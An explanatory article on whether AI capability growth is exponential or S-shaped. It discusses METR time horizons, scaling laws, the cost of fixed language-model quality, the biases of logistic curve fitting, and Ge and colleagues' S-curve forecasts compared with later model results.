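# Is AI progress exponential or S-shaped? Capability trends, the falling cost of a fixed language-model quality, and rising spending

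## What do "exponential", "S-curve" and "fixed quality" mean here?

Artificial intelligence has improved fast since about 2019, but researchers disagree about the shape of the improvement. Much of the argument is about a chart from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The chart tracks the length of software tasks that the frontier (the most capable models at a given date) can complete. In 2025, METR's researchers found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and projected that if the trend continued, AI would be able to complete many month-long tasks in about five years. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data through November 2025 and puts its steepest point in June 2025. A curve of that kind levels off at twice its June 2025 value.

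Both camps can also point to falling training costs. Each year it takes less computing power and less money to train a language model that predicts text as well as some older model did. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing power required halves roughly every eight months. Someone who expects growth to continue can argue that this trend multiplies the effect of every dollar developers spend. Someone who expects growth to level off can reply that spending on the newest models keeps rising anyway, as it would if each further improvement were more expensive.

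### The curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant factor per unit of time. The formula is y = y₀·e^(rt), where y₀ is the starting value, t is time and r is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69/r. Growth follows this formula when the rate of change is proportional to the present size, dy/dt = ry. On a linear axis, the curve looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply, but the position of the apparent bend depends only on how the chart is scaled. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal factors, the same growth is a straight line.

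The standard S-curve is the logistic curve, which Pierre-François Verhulst devised in the 1830s to describe populations that run short of food and space:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when y reaches half of K. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the S-curve by subtracting a term from the exponential's equation, which gives dy/dt = ry − ry²/K. The subtracted term hardly matters while y is small. The growth rate is still 99% of r when y is at 1% of the ceiling and 90% of r at 10% of the ceiling, and it falls to half of r at the inflection point.

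If an exponential and a logistic curve both start at 1 and double every year at first, and the logistic has a ceiling of 1,000, then after five years the exponential is at 32 and the logistic at 31. They reach 256 and 204 after eight years, 1,024 and 506 after ten, and 32,768 and 970 after fifteen. On a linear axis the logistic traces the familiar S. On a logarithmic axis it is a straight line that gradually flattens, so the sign to look for there is a falling slope rather than an S.

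Superexponential growth has a shrinking doubling time, so it curves upward on a logarithmic axis. Its most extreme form is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, y = 1/(1 − t/12), with t in years, doubles after six years, again after three more, and again after another one and a half, and it diverges in year twelve. Ord shows that superexponential growth need not diverge. If the rate of change is proportional to y², the curve diverges, but if it is proportional to y·log y, the curve grows faster than any exponential and still stays finite at every date.

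Hardly anyone expects an exponential to run forever or a real quantity to reach infinity. Ord notes that an exponential is often a good model of the start of a compounding process that later hits a limit, and that a hyperbola can be used the same way. The limit may be many orders of magnitude above the starting point. So in practice, people disagree less about whether AI progress has a limit than about how high it is and how soon the slope starts to fall.

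### Prediction, loss and perplexity

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. In later stages, especially reinforcement learning, developers reward it for good answers or completed tasks. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that, roughly, pretraining supplies the knowledge and the later stages let the model draw on it.

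Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text, and lower is better. In Raschka's example, the model is given the words "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate", the word that came next. The loss is the average, over every token in a test text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. It is also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is e raised to the loss.

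A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of ln 4 = 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely options. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/2 half the time and 1/8 the other half also has a perplexity of 4, because the loss averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Perfect prediction would mean a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. At any level, cutting the loss by 0.1 cuts perplexity by a little under 10%.

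Perplexity also measures how well a model can compress text. The higher the probability a model assigns to a text, the fewer bits the text takes to store, and a perplexity of 4 corresponds to 2 bits per token. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, builds on this equivalence to argue that progress in training better compressors is the key to following the advance of AI, and that developers should compare their models by perplexity.

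In the cost trend, "fixed quality" means a fixed loss or perplexity on a particular test text. The score depends partly on how predictable the text is, which differs between computer code and encyclopedia articles, and it can also change with how a developer splits text into tokens. A model with a perplexity of 10 on one test is therefore not necessarily as good as a model with a perplexity of 10 on another.

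Models can also become more useful at a fixed perplexity, because pretraining sets the perplexity and what developers add afterwards can raise performance without changing it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose developers publish the trained parameters. He estimated that, with the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model held constant, capability scores still rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). A cost series at constant perplexity therefore leaves out a good part of the improvement.

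### Compute and the scaling law

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Loss falls as compute rises, and it does so regularly enough for researchers to fit a formula, known as a scaling law. The simplest version is

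L = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. A is a constant that sets the size of the removable part of the loss. The exponent α, a small positive number, sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. E is the floor, or irreducible loss, which remains however much compute is used because even an ideal predictor could not be certain which word a person will write next.

Ho and colleagues start from a fuller version, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, with separate terms for model size N and data D. If a developer always splits compute C between N and D in the best proportion, both terms shrink as the same power of C, so the fuller law reduces to the simple one with new constants.

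Suppose, for illustration, that E is 1.70, α is 0.15 and today's loss is 2.10, so 0.40 of it is removable. Ten times the compute multiplies the removable part by 10^(−0.15), or 0.71, and the loss drops to 1.98. Another factor of ten brings it to 1.90. Each tenfold increase removes the same share of the remaining removable loss, so the absolute gains shrink. Repeating the first drop of 0.12 from 1.98 would take about 35 times the compute instead of ten.

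This floor on loss does not establish the ceiling of an S-curve in capability, because a small further drop in loss might bring a large gain in what a model can do, or a trivial one. E is also hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues, who worked with about 231 models, mostly left it out of their fits because they could not estimate it well from their data, and they report that this made no practical difference to their halving times. Researchers can therefore measure how fast methods improve without knowing how much room is left.

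Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, whether it comes from better model designs, training procedures or data. A method is twice as efficient as another if it gets the same result with half the compute. Effective compute is the physical compute used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference year. A developer who uses ten times the compute of the reference year, with methods four times as efficient, has 40 times the effective compute. Effective compute takes the place of C in the scaling law.

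Ho and colleagues model the efficiency gain as exponential, with one constant rate for model size and another for data. Their halving time therefore reflects the average rate over 2012 to 2023. Because the estimate assumes a steady rate, it isn't evidence that the rate was steady. They also tried models in which the scaling exponents change over time, and these fitted about as well.

### Time horizon and the capabilities index

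Perplexity doesn't directly measure how well a model performs tasks. Ordinary test scores can't exceed 100%, so they must flatten as models approach a perfect result, even if the models keep improving just as fast. Two other measures are meant to avoid this problem.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They gave 170 tasks to people and AI models, timed the people who succeeded, and found the task length at which each model's fitted chance of success was 50%. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, co-author David Rein gives examples ranging from picking out which file probably holds a password (a few seconds) to repairing a neural network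 whose internal word representations have been scrambled (about eight hours).

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

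The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gives each model a single score based on its results on many standard tests (benchmarks). Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks. When the same models have been run on several benchmarks, their results show which benchmarks are harder, which lets Epoch AI put models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply the benchmark separates models. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

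The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, so it makes little sense to ask whether the ECI doubles. On a given benchmark, a fixed gain in points multiplies the ratio of expected marks won to marks lost by a fixed factor. Ten points multiply it by about 8 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a steep slope, and by about 2.2 on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope. A straight line in ECI over time is therefore closer to a straight line on a logarithmic axis than to slow, linear growth.

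The S-curve in dispute describes capability over time. The literature contains many logistic curves, which are also S-shaped, but most have no bearing on whether progress will level off. METR uses one to relate a model's success to the length of a task, and Epoch AI uses one to relate a score to capability, but neither curve has time on its horizontal axis.

### Old quality and new quality

Whether training AI is getting cheaper or more expensive depends on which cost is meant. The cost of a fixed quality is what a developer would pay today to match an earlier model's performance. It falls as methods improve and as chips deliver more operations per dollar. The cost of the frontier is what a developer pays to train the newest and best model, and it has been rising.

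Under the illustrative scaling law above, the cost of a fixed quality can fall while the cost of training a better model rises. Suppose a model with a loss of 2.10 cost $100 million to train in 2024, methods become twice as efficient every year, and the price of an operation stays the same. A developer could then match that model for $50 million in 2025 and $25 million in 2026. But a loss of 1.98 takes ten times the effective compute. Since methods would be only twice as efficient by 2025, reaching that loss then would take five times the original spending, or $500 million. A further drop of the same size by 2026 would cost nearly $9 billion. A developer who kept the budget at $100 million would still reach 1.98, a little over three years after the first model.

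In this invented case, the price of the old quality halves every year while equal reductions in loss become prohibitively expensive. So a steady fall in the cost of a fixed quality doesn't show that the next step is affordable. Rising frontier spending also doesn't show that progress is running out, because developers spend more both when a given step becomes harder and when they expect a better model to earn more. Total spending alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

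## Can data show that a curve will flatten before it does?

Past values of a quantity rarely show where it will level off until it has covered much of the distance. The reason is in the logistic equation itself. Dividing it by y gives the growth rate at any moment:

(dy/dt)/y = r(1 − y/K)

The growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. The table shows this for a quantity that at first doubles every seven months, roughly the pace METR found for its time horizon.

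| Share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time at that moment | Shortfall from a pure exponential | Time until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1 months | 1% | 46 months |
| 10% | 7.8 months | 10% | 22 months |
| 25% | 9.3 months | 25% | 11 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 50% | none |

The logistic takes 24 months to climb from 1% to 10% of its ceiling. It grows tenfold in that time, while an exponential that kept the initial rate would grow elevenfold. An analyst with only those two years of data doesn't know the initial rate, so the curves are even harder to tell apart. An exponential that doubles every 7.3 months matches the logistic at both end points and stays within 3% of it in between. Measurements of AI capability are much too rough to show a 3% difference, and at the end of the 24 months the inflection point is less than two years away.

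Rearranging the equation gives a formula for the ceiling, K = y·r/(r − g), where g is the current growth rate. If g is measured as 90% of r, the estimated ceiling is ten times the present level. At 95% it is twenty times, and at 100% there is no ceiling. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?* (2019) reports that an equivalent formula was unworkable for most of the countries studied. Solar capacity was still growing at its early rate in China, Japan and Britain, and faster than that in India and the United States.

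A deeper difficulty is that a real process need not slow down the way a logistic does. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) treats an S-curve as the product of a growth term and a damping term, which for the logistic is 1 − y/K, where K is the ceiling. In one of its examples, damping starts only when y reaches half the ceiling, so growth is purely exponential until then. Two such curves that differ only in their ceilings, 1 and 5, are identical until y reaches 0.5, so even unlimited perfect measurements before that point couldn't distinguish them.

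### Fitting a ceiling to part of a curve

Statisticians can test how well early data reveal a curve's ceiling by generating data from a curve whose ceiling they know, hiding the later part, and estimating the ceiling from the rest. The blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve* does this on a small scale, with 16 noisy points at a time. Standard software could not estimate the ceiling from points in the first 12% of the climb, or from points up to the inflection point. With points up to 88% of the ceiling, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 times the true value. This was a harsh test, because the noise was 5% of the ceiling, which is large relative to the earliest values.

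Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis ran about 35,000 fits on simulated logistic data for *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and the error on each point is below 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of its true value with 90% confidence. That accuracy is useful, but it is possible only once the curve has reached its inflection point. The rule also depends on the data being logistic, which nobody can assume of AI progress.

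Fits to earlier data tend to set the ceiling too low. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, writes that all fitting programs generally have this bias and that noisier data make it worse. To compensate, he runs several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. His forecast for American Nobel laureates still proved 18% too low ten years later, an error he considers within the expected range.

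In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) measured the bias using 10,000 simulated series for each stage of growth. When the data covered only the first 5% of the curve, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40% of the true value, even with a fitting method that matched the way he had generated the data. Ordinary nonlinear least squares gave a median of 70%, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to twenty times it. The downward bias lasted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve. Estimates of the initial growth rate were about right at every stage.

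Sandberg and colleagues found a related pattern in a simulated epidemic. As they added data, the estimated inflection point kept falling close to the date of the forecast, until the real one arrived. So an S-curve fit that places a growing quantity at its inflection point, halfway up, is weak evidence that the quantity is really there, because the method often gives this result when the true ceiling is far away. But the bias isn't universal. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) refits a logistic to home solar installations after removing the latest months of data. As in other work, the estimates settled only once the data extended past the peak, but they were biased in the opposite direction from those in an earlier study that used a different model and fitting method.

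A close fit to past data does not make a forecast reliable. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fits logistic curves to French COVID-19 cases from March 2020. Every fit had an R² (the share of the variation in the data that the curve reproduces) above 0.99, yet the fits were highly sensitive to the last data point.

Data from other technologies can partly make up for a short series. Wagenvoort and his co-authors collected 120 historical growth curves and found that they typically slow down earlier than a logistic does. In the curve that fitted best, the growth rate is about r(1 − (y/K)^(2/3)). At a tenth of the ceiling, growth would already be 22% below its initial rate, and a seven-month doubling time would have become nearly nine months. Real technologies may therefore show signs of slowing earlier than the table above suggests.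 When the researchers included this pattern in their forecasts and tested them on past data, outcomes fell within the stated ranges about as often as they should.

But those ranges are very wide. For solar power in 2050, the median forecast is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% interval from 13 to 470. The sample also includes only technologies whose data cover a complete S-curve, so it can't show how often growth continues for much longer than expected. Most of these curves track how widely people use a technology, which has more obvious limits than its capability.

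### Forecasts that missed in both directions

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to stall. In early 2016 it projected that the world would add 50 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, with a decline starting in 2017, according to ScienceAlert. Two years later its baseline scenario had annual additions declining to 90 gigawatts by 2035, pv magazine reported in *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). That low point was almost double the 50 gigawatts projected in 2016. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, then projected that installations would stay at about that level. In May 2021 the agency raised its six-month-old forecast for wind and solar growth by 25%, Evans reported in *‘Exceptional new normal’*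 (2021).

Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) lists the solar forecasts among cases where forecasters predicted too early that a trend would flatten. The list also includes the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN repeatedly predicted that the decline would slow, but birth rates kept falling at the same pace. The decline must end somewhere, since a birth rate can't go below zero, but as the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) acknowledged, nobody knows how low fertility will fall. Alexander also lists the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data.

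Oil forecasts suggest that knowing a limit exists is not enough to predict when growth will stop. The amount of oil in the ground is finite, and production data go back a long way. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues describe a steady stream of later forecasts that world production would soon peak, while it continued to rise.

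Growth can also stop while people are still extrapolating it. Alexander's example is the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines, from propellers to turbojets and then ramjets. It stopped at about 3,500 km/h, partly because ramjets had reached their limit and partly because no government or company wanted to pay for something faster. Anyone who had extended the trend from the propeller and early jet eras would have predicted much faster aircraft than exist today. Processor clock speeds similarly rose for decades and then stalled in the 2000s.

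These cases show that both errors happen, but not how often. Alexander chose his examples to make a point, and people remember a forecast that was wrong year after year better than one that was about right. The IEA's scenarios depended on assumptions about government policy rather than on fitted S-curves, so they show that analysts who reason about causes can also predict the end of a trend too early.

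### Successive S-curves

The airspeed record rose for so long because engineers replaced each type of engine as it neared its limit. A series of S-curves can add up to roughly an exponential if each new technology arrives after a constant interval and has a ceiling a constant factor above the last. For example, if a new technology takes over every six years and levels off at ten times the ceiling of the one before, the total grows tenfold every six years, doubling about every 1.8 years. On a logarithmic axis, it follows a straight line with some waviness.

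If each technology adds the same absolute amount as the last, the total grows linearly, so its percentage growth rate falls. If a replacement comes twelve years after its predecessor instead of six, growth plateaus in between, and if none comes, the plateau is permanent. Modis calculates that succession is smoothest when the new process is 3% complete as the old one reaches about 90%. He also notes that a large S-curve can be a cascade of smaller ones, so a history of successful replacements is compatible with both a long exponential and the lower half of one large S-curve.

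Evidence that a particular method is reaching its limit doesn't show that the overall trend will flatten. Computer clock speeds stalled, but chips kept performing more operations per second because designers put more processors on each one. Alexander similarly argues that when the supply of AI training data looked like a barrier, researchers repeatedly found new ways to generate more, though he admits that nobody knows how long they can keep doing this.

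### Does a trend last as long again?

Alexander accepts that every exponential ends, but he objects to inferring that the end must be near. He writes that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it. Where that isn't possible, he proposes a default he calls Lindy's Law, which is to expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

He explains the intuition with a geyser. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, a visitor is very unlikely to see it erupt in the next hour, because they would have to arrive in the last tiny fraction of the cycle. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

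The calculation behind this is short. Let t be the age of a trend and T its total lifetime, and assume that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in that lifetime. The fraction already over, t/T, is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the trend to last at least s more years, T must be at least t + s, so the fraction can be at most t/(t + s). The probability of that is

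P(at least s more years) = t/(t + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, and the chance that it ends sooner is 22%. The probability is one half when s = t, which is the "as long again" rule, so the median is seven more years. The mean is infinite, because the formula gives a 10% chance of another 63 years and a 1% chance of another 693. It also gives a 10% chance that the trend ends within about nine months, so the forecast is extremely vague.

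The rule's estimate also depends heavily on the trend's starting date. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 12.5% if it began with the 2012 breakthrough in neural-network image recognition, but 57% if a new trend began with reasoning models in late 2024, about a year and a half before the essay. Alexander calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary, and the rule gives no way to choose a starting date.

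What counts as the end of a trend is also unclear. An S-curve slows gradually, so one observer might say the trend ended when the doubling time had lengthened by a quarter, while another might wait until growth had almost stopped. Alexander applies the rule to the time before a trend "changes shape", which would include speeding up. On that reading, part of the 22% covers cases where AI progress accelerates.

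The assumption that the present is a random moment in the trend's lifetime is also doubtful, because people tend to ask how long a trend will last when it has become conspicuous or when they think it is slowing. And a forecaster who knows anything about the causes has better information than the trend's age. Alexander agrees with this last point. He says forecasters who study AI's inputs expect developers to be able to keep scaling at the current rate for another few years, and he offers the rule to readers who don't trust those forecasters.

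He concludes from this that anyone who says the trend will never reach some alarming level has to present a model of the causes or explain why the default doesn't apply. That seems a fair reply to people who merely point out that all exponentials end. But the same default also counts against confident extrapolation, because it gives a seven-year-old trend only a 58% chance of lasting five more years.

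### Growth needs inputs

People who object to exponential charts have a better argument than the slogan Alexander attacks. Growth uses up resources or depends on other inputs growing, and a model that leaves these out is incomplete. An exponential fitted to seven years of data may predict the eighth year very well, but anyone who extends it for another ten years also assumes, usually without saying so, that every necessary input will keep pace.

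A model with inputs can sometimes show where growth will stop while the curve still looks exponential. Suppose each person with a new disease at first infects three others. New infections will stop rising once two-thirds of the population is immune, because each case then infects only one other person on average. An epidemiologist can work this out in the first weeks from the rate of spread and the size of the population. Alexander himself uses epidemics as an example of a process that people understand well enough to forecast.

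The method's accuracy depends on how well it models the inputs, and these can change, as people's behaviour does when an epidemic spreads. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 that put the eventual number of COVID-19 infections worldwide at 14.12 million. When they wrote in 2021, the count was at least ten times higher, partly because forecasters hadn't modelled the later waves. Similarly, the total amount of oil in the ground may be fixed, but the amount that companies can extract at a profit depends on prices and technology. A limited input therefore limits growth only if nobody can find more of it, use it more efficiently or replace it.

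For AI, the main inputs are computing power, the money and electricity to supply it, training data, and research that makes better use of all of them. Some of these face physical and financial limits. If growth in one input slows, another must speed up to keep capability on trend. Forecasters can therefore measure the inputs as well as the capability curve, and Alexander himself lists the projected growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress among the obvious things a sceptic should have calculated. Developers order chips and start construction well before they train the models that will use them, so a slowdown in computing power could show up in those orders before it affected test scores.

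## Has the measured trend in AI capability started to bend?

Ge and colleagues argue with their opponents over the same data, METR's series of time horizons. The series began in March 2025 with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The paper's 170 tasks include fixing the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes a person nine minutes, and seven machine learning research problems, which take eight hours each. The longest software tasks take up to 30 hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no human timing.

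The analysis has two steps. In the first, the researchers fit a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. In the second step, the researchers plot the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240.

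The horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The researchers trusted the slope more than any single horizon. Tasks that take people equally long differ a lot in how hard they are for models, so a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon without changing the slope. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% made the horizons four to six times shorter but left the doubling time almost unchanged, at 204 days.

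Even then, the trend showed signs of speeding up. o3's horizon was above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and the doubling time for 2024 models alone was 143 days. Extending the line, with its uncertainty, put a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

### An inflection point in June 2025?

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025. METR's estimates for models released on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 (revised down from 110) and 109 minutes for Grok 4, so a curve that fits them passes through about 100 minutes in June. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling is near 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

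METR had also fitted a logistic curve, and its inflection point was far in the future. METR had a shorter series then, but the disagreement is probably due more to how each team measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for an old model as for a new one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so an error's weight depends only on its size in minutes.

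A curve fitted in raw minutes depends almost entirely on the handful of models from 2025, because it can miss earlier models by a large factor and add little to the total error. Suppose a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes, which is 60 times too long, and gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 150 minutes, when METR measured 173. The squared error in minutes is about 4 for GPT-2 and 529 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In logarithms, GPT-2's squared error is about 800 times as large as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's.

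A logistic curve that can describe 2025 doesn't describe progress since 2019, because its values for earlier models are far too low. For example, a logistic with a ceiling of 200 minutes and its midpoint on 6 June 2025 has an initial doubling time of about 75 days if it passes through the 56 minutes that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Extended back to March 2023, this curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of six seconds, whereas METR measured more than five minutes. For GPT-2 it gives less than a hundred-thousandth of a second.

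It makes more sense to fit the logarithms of METR's measurements than the raw minutes, because the uncertainty is roughly proportional to the estimate. GPT-4's 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, a width of about 8 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs from 81 to 411, a width of 330. In both cases, the bounds are roughly a factor of two from the estimate.

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. These correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes, both small compared with the uncertainty in the newest horizons. They also concede that the comparison is unfair, because they fitted the curves by different criteria and then scored them all on one. Their more flexible exponential model shows how much this matters. It can reproduce METR's curve exactly if one of its terms is zero, but its error was 2,875, more than eight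 times that of the simpler curve, because they had fitted it to AI models' successes and failures on tasks rather than to horizon lengths in minutes.

Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the forecasts of it are. They don't claim to have shown that progress is levelling off. Their claim is reasonable given the data they used, because 15 points with wide intervals can't exclude a bend at the very end, though results from later models can.

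### What the next models did

The last model in the fit, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, came out on 19 November 2025. Ge and colleagues' 15 models don't include Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released later that month. METR published its horizon on 19 December, about seven weeks before the date on their preprint. On the same 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, well above a ceiling of 200 minutes. But the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone didn't refute the curve.

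In January 2026, METR adopted a new suite of 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous suite (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The table gives estimates for a few models on each suite, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Release | Original suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
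| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not measured | about 12 hours (5.3–66 hours) |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. It shows that the single S-curve failed within about three months of the last model used to fit it. The new tasks raised some horizons, so the curve's ceiling has to be adjusted before comparing it with the new figures. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, the largest increase METR reported. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at 310 minutes (5.2 hours), which is slightly below the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval and less than half its central estimate.

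Logistic fits tend to put the inflection point near the latest data, and the June 2025 date looks like a result of that tendency. Someone could fit a new logistic to the longer series, with a later inflection point and a higher ceiling, but the new date could easily be wrong for the same reason.

### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues have a second model, and it deserves more attention because it comes with a causal story. They divide a model's ability into a base, which comes from pretraining and related work, and reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released the first model trained specifically to reason, o1-preview, in September 2024. In their account, progress in the base was slowing by then because scaling had become so expensive, and reasoning kept the overall trend going. The formula is

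h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

where b and r are both logistic curves in time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their sizes. The reasoning term applies only to models that reason. Ge and colleagues multiply the two parts because they think reasoning is useless without a strong base and makes a strong base much more useful. In their fit, the base passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026.

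They also prove a theorem about products of this kind, for logistic curves with the same growth rate and evenly spaced inflection points. When factors multiply, their percentage growth rates add, so while three such curves are all in their exponential phase, their product grows three times as fast as any one of them. Its growth slows as each curve flattens, and it levels off after the last one does. Until the last inflection point, the product keeps growing by a substantial percentage, so an observer might well take the whole stretch for an exponential.

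The growth rate falls at every step, though. With three curves, the doubling time becomes one and a half times as long after the first inflection point and three times as long after the second. On a logarithmic axis, the theorem's product therefore bends downward throughout, whereas METR's series had bent slightly upward. The theorem shows that staggered S-curves can look like sustained growth, but it doesn't explain why growth would speed up. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted can produce a temporary acceleration, because its reasoning factor, 1 + γ₂·r, stays close to 1 until reasoning starts to matter and then rises quickly.

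The S-curve forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and levels off afterwards, so results from an AI model released in spring 2026 can't show which of the two is right, though they can show that both are wrong. By the end of 2025, METR's doubling time for the original suite was 196 days. Growing at that rate from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, the time horizon would reach about 6.4 hours in early July 2026. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of around 12 hours five months earlier. Measured progress was therefore already ahead of the old exponential, and also ahead of the S-curve, which was still close to it.

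The model also limits how far the horizon can grow. By June 2026 its base is close to its ceiling and its reasoning curve is halfway up, so their product can only slightly more than double after that. If the product was about six and a half hours then, it can't get much past 13 or 14. METR's results from November 2026, discussed below, include horizons of up to 27 hours. Those come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the fitted model's limit looks far too low.

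The idea behind Ge and colleagues' forecast is more plausible than its numbers. Reasoning may well follow an S-curve with a later inflection point than they estimated, and a third component might take over when it flattens. They say that their forecast depends on no new breakthrough of similar size, and that curve fitting can't settle whether one is coming. But if researchers can add another component to the model whenever growth continues, it gives no firm prediction of when growth will stop.

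### Scoring curves on data they haven't seen

Predicting points left out of the fit is a better test of a curve than matching the points used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) applies this test to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

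The researchers tried eight shapes on each measure:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line that may change slope once
- five shapes that curve upward to different degrees, the most extreme of them a hyperbola

Because METR's series is in logarithms, every upward-curving shape there means superexponential growth.

They fitted each shape to the early data only, which for METR's series meant models up to January 2024, and measured how far its predictions for the next six months were from what happened. Then they added the next data point, fitted everything again and repeated this until the data ran out. This method, called expanding-window validation, mimics real forecasting because each prediction uses only earlier data. They also checked whether dropping single points changed the ranking, and whether it mattered how they chose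 the models to include. Their broad conclusions held up.

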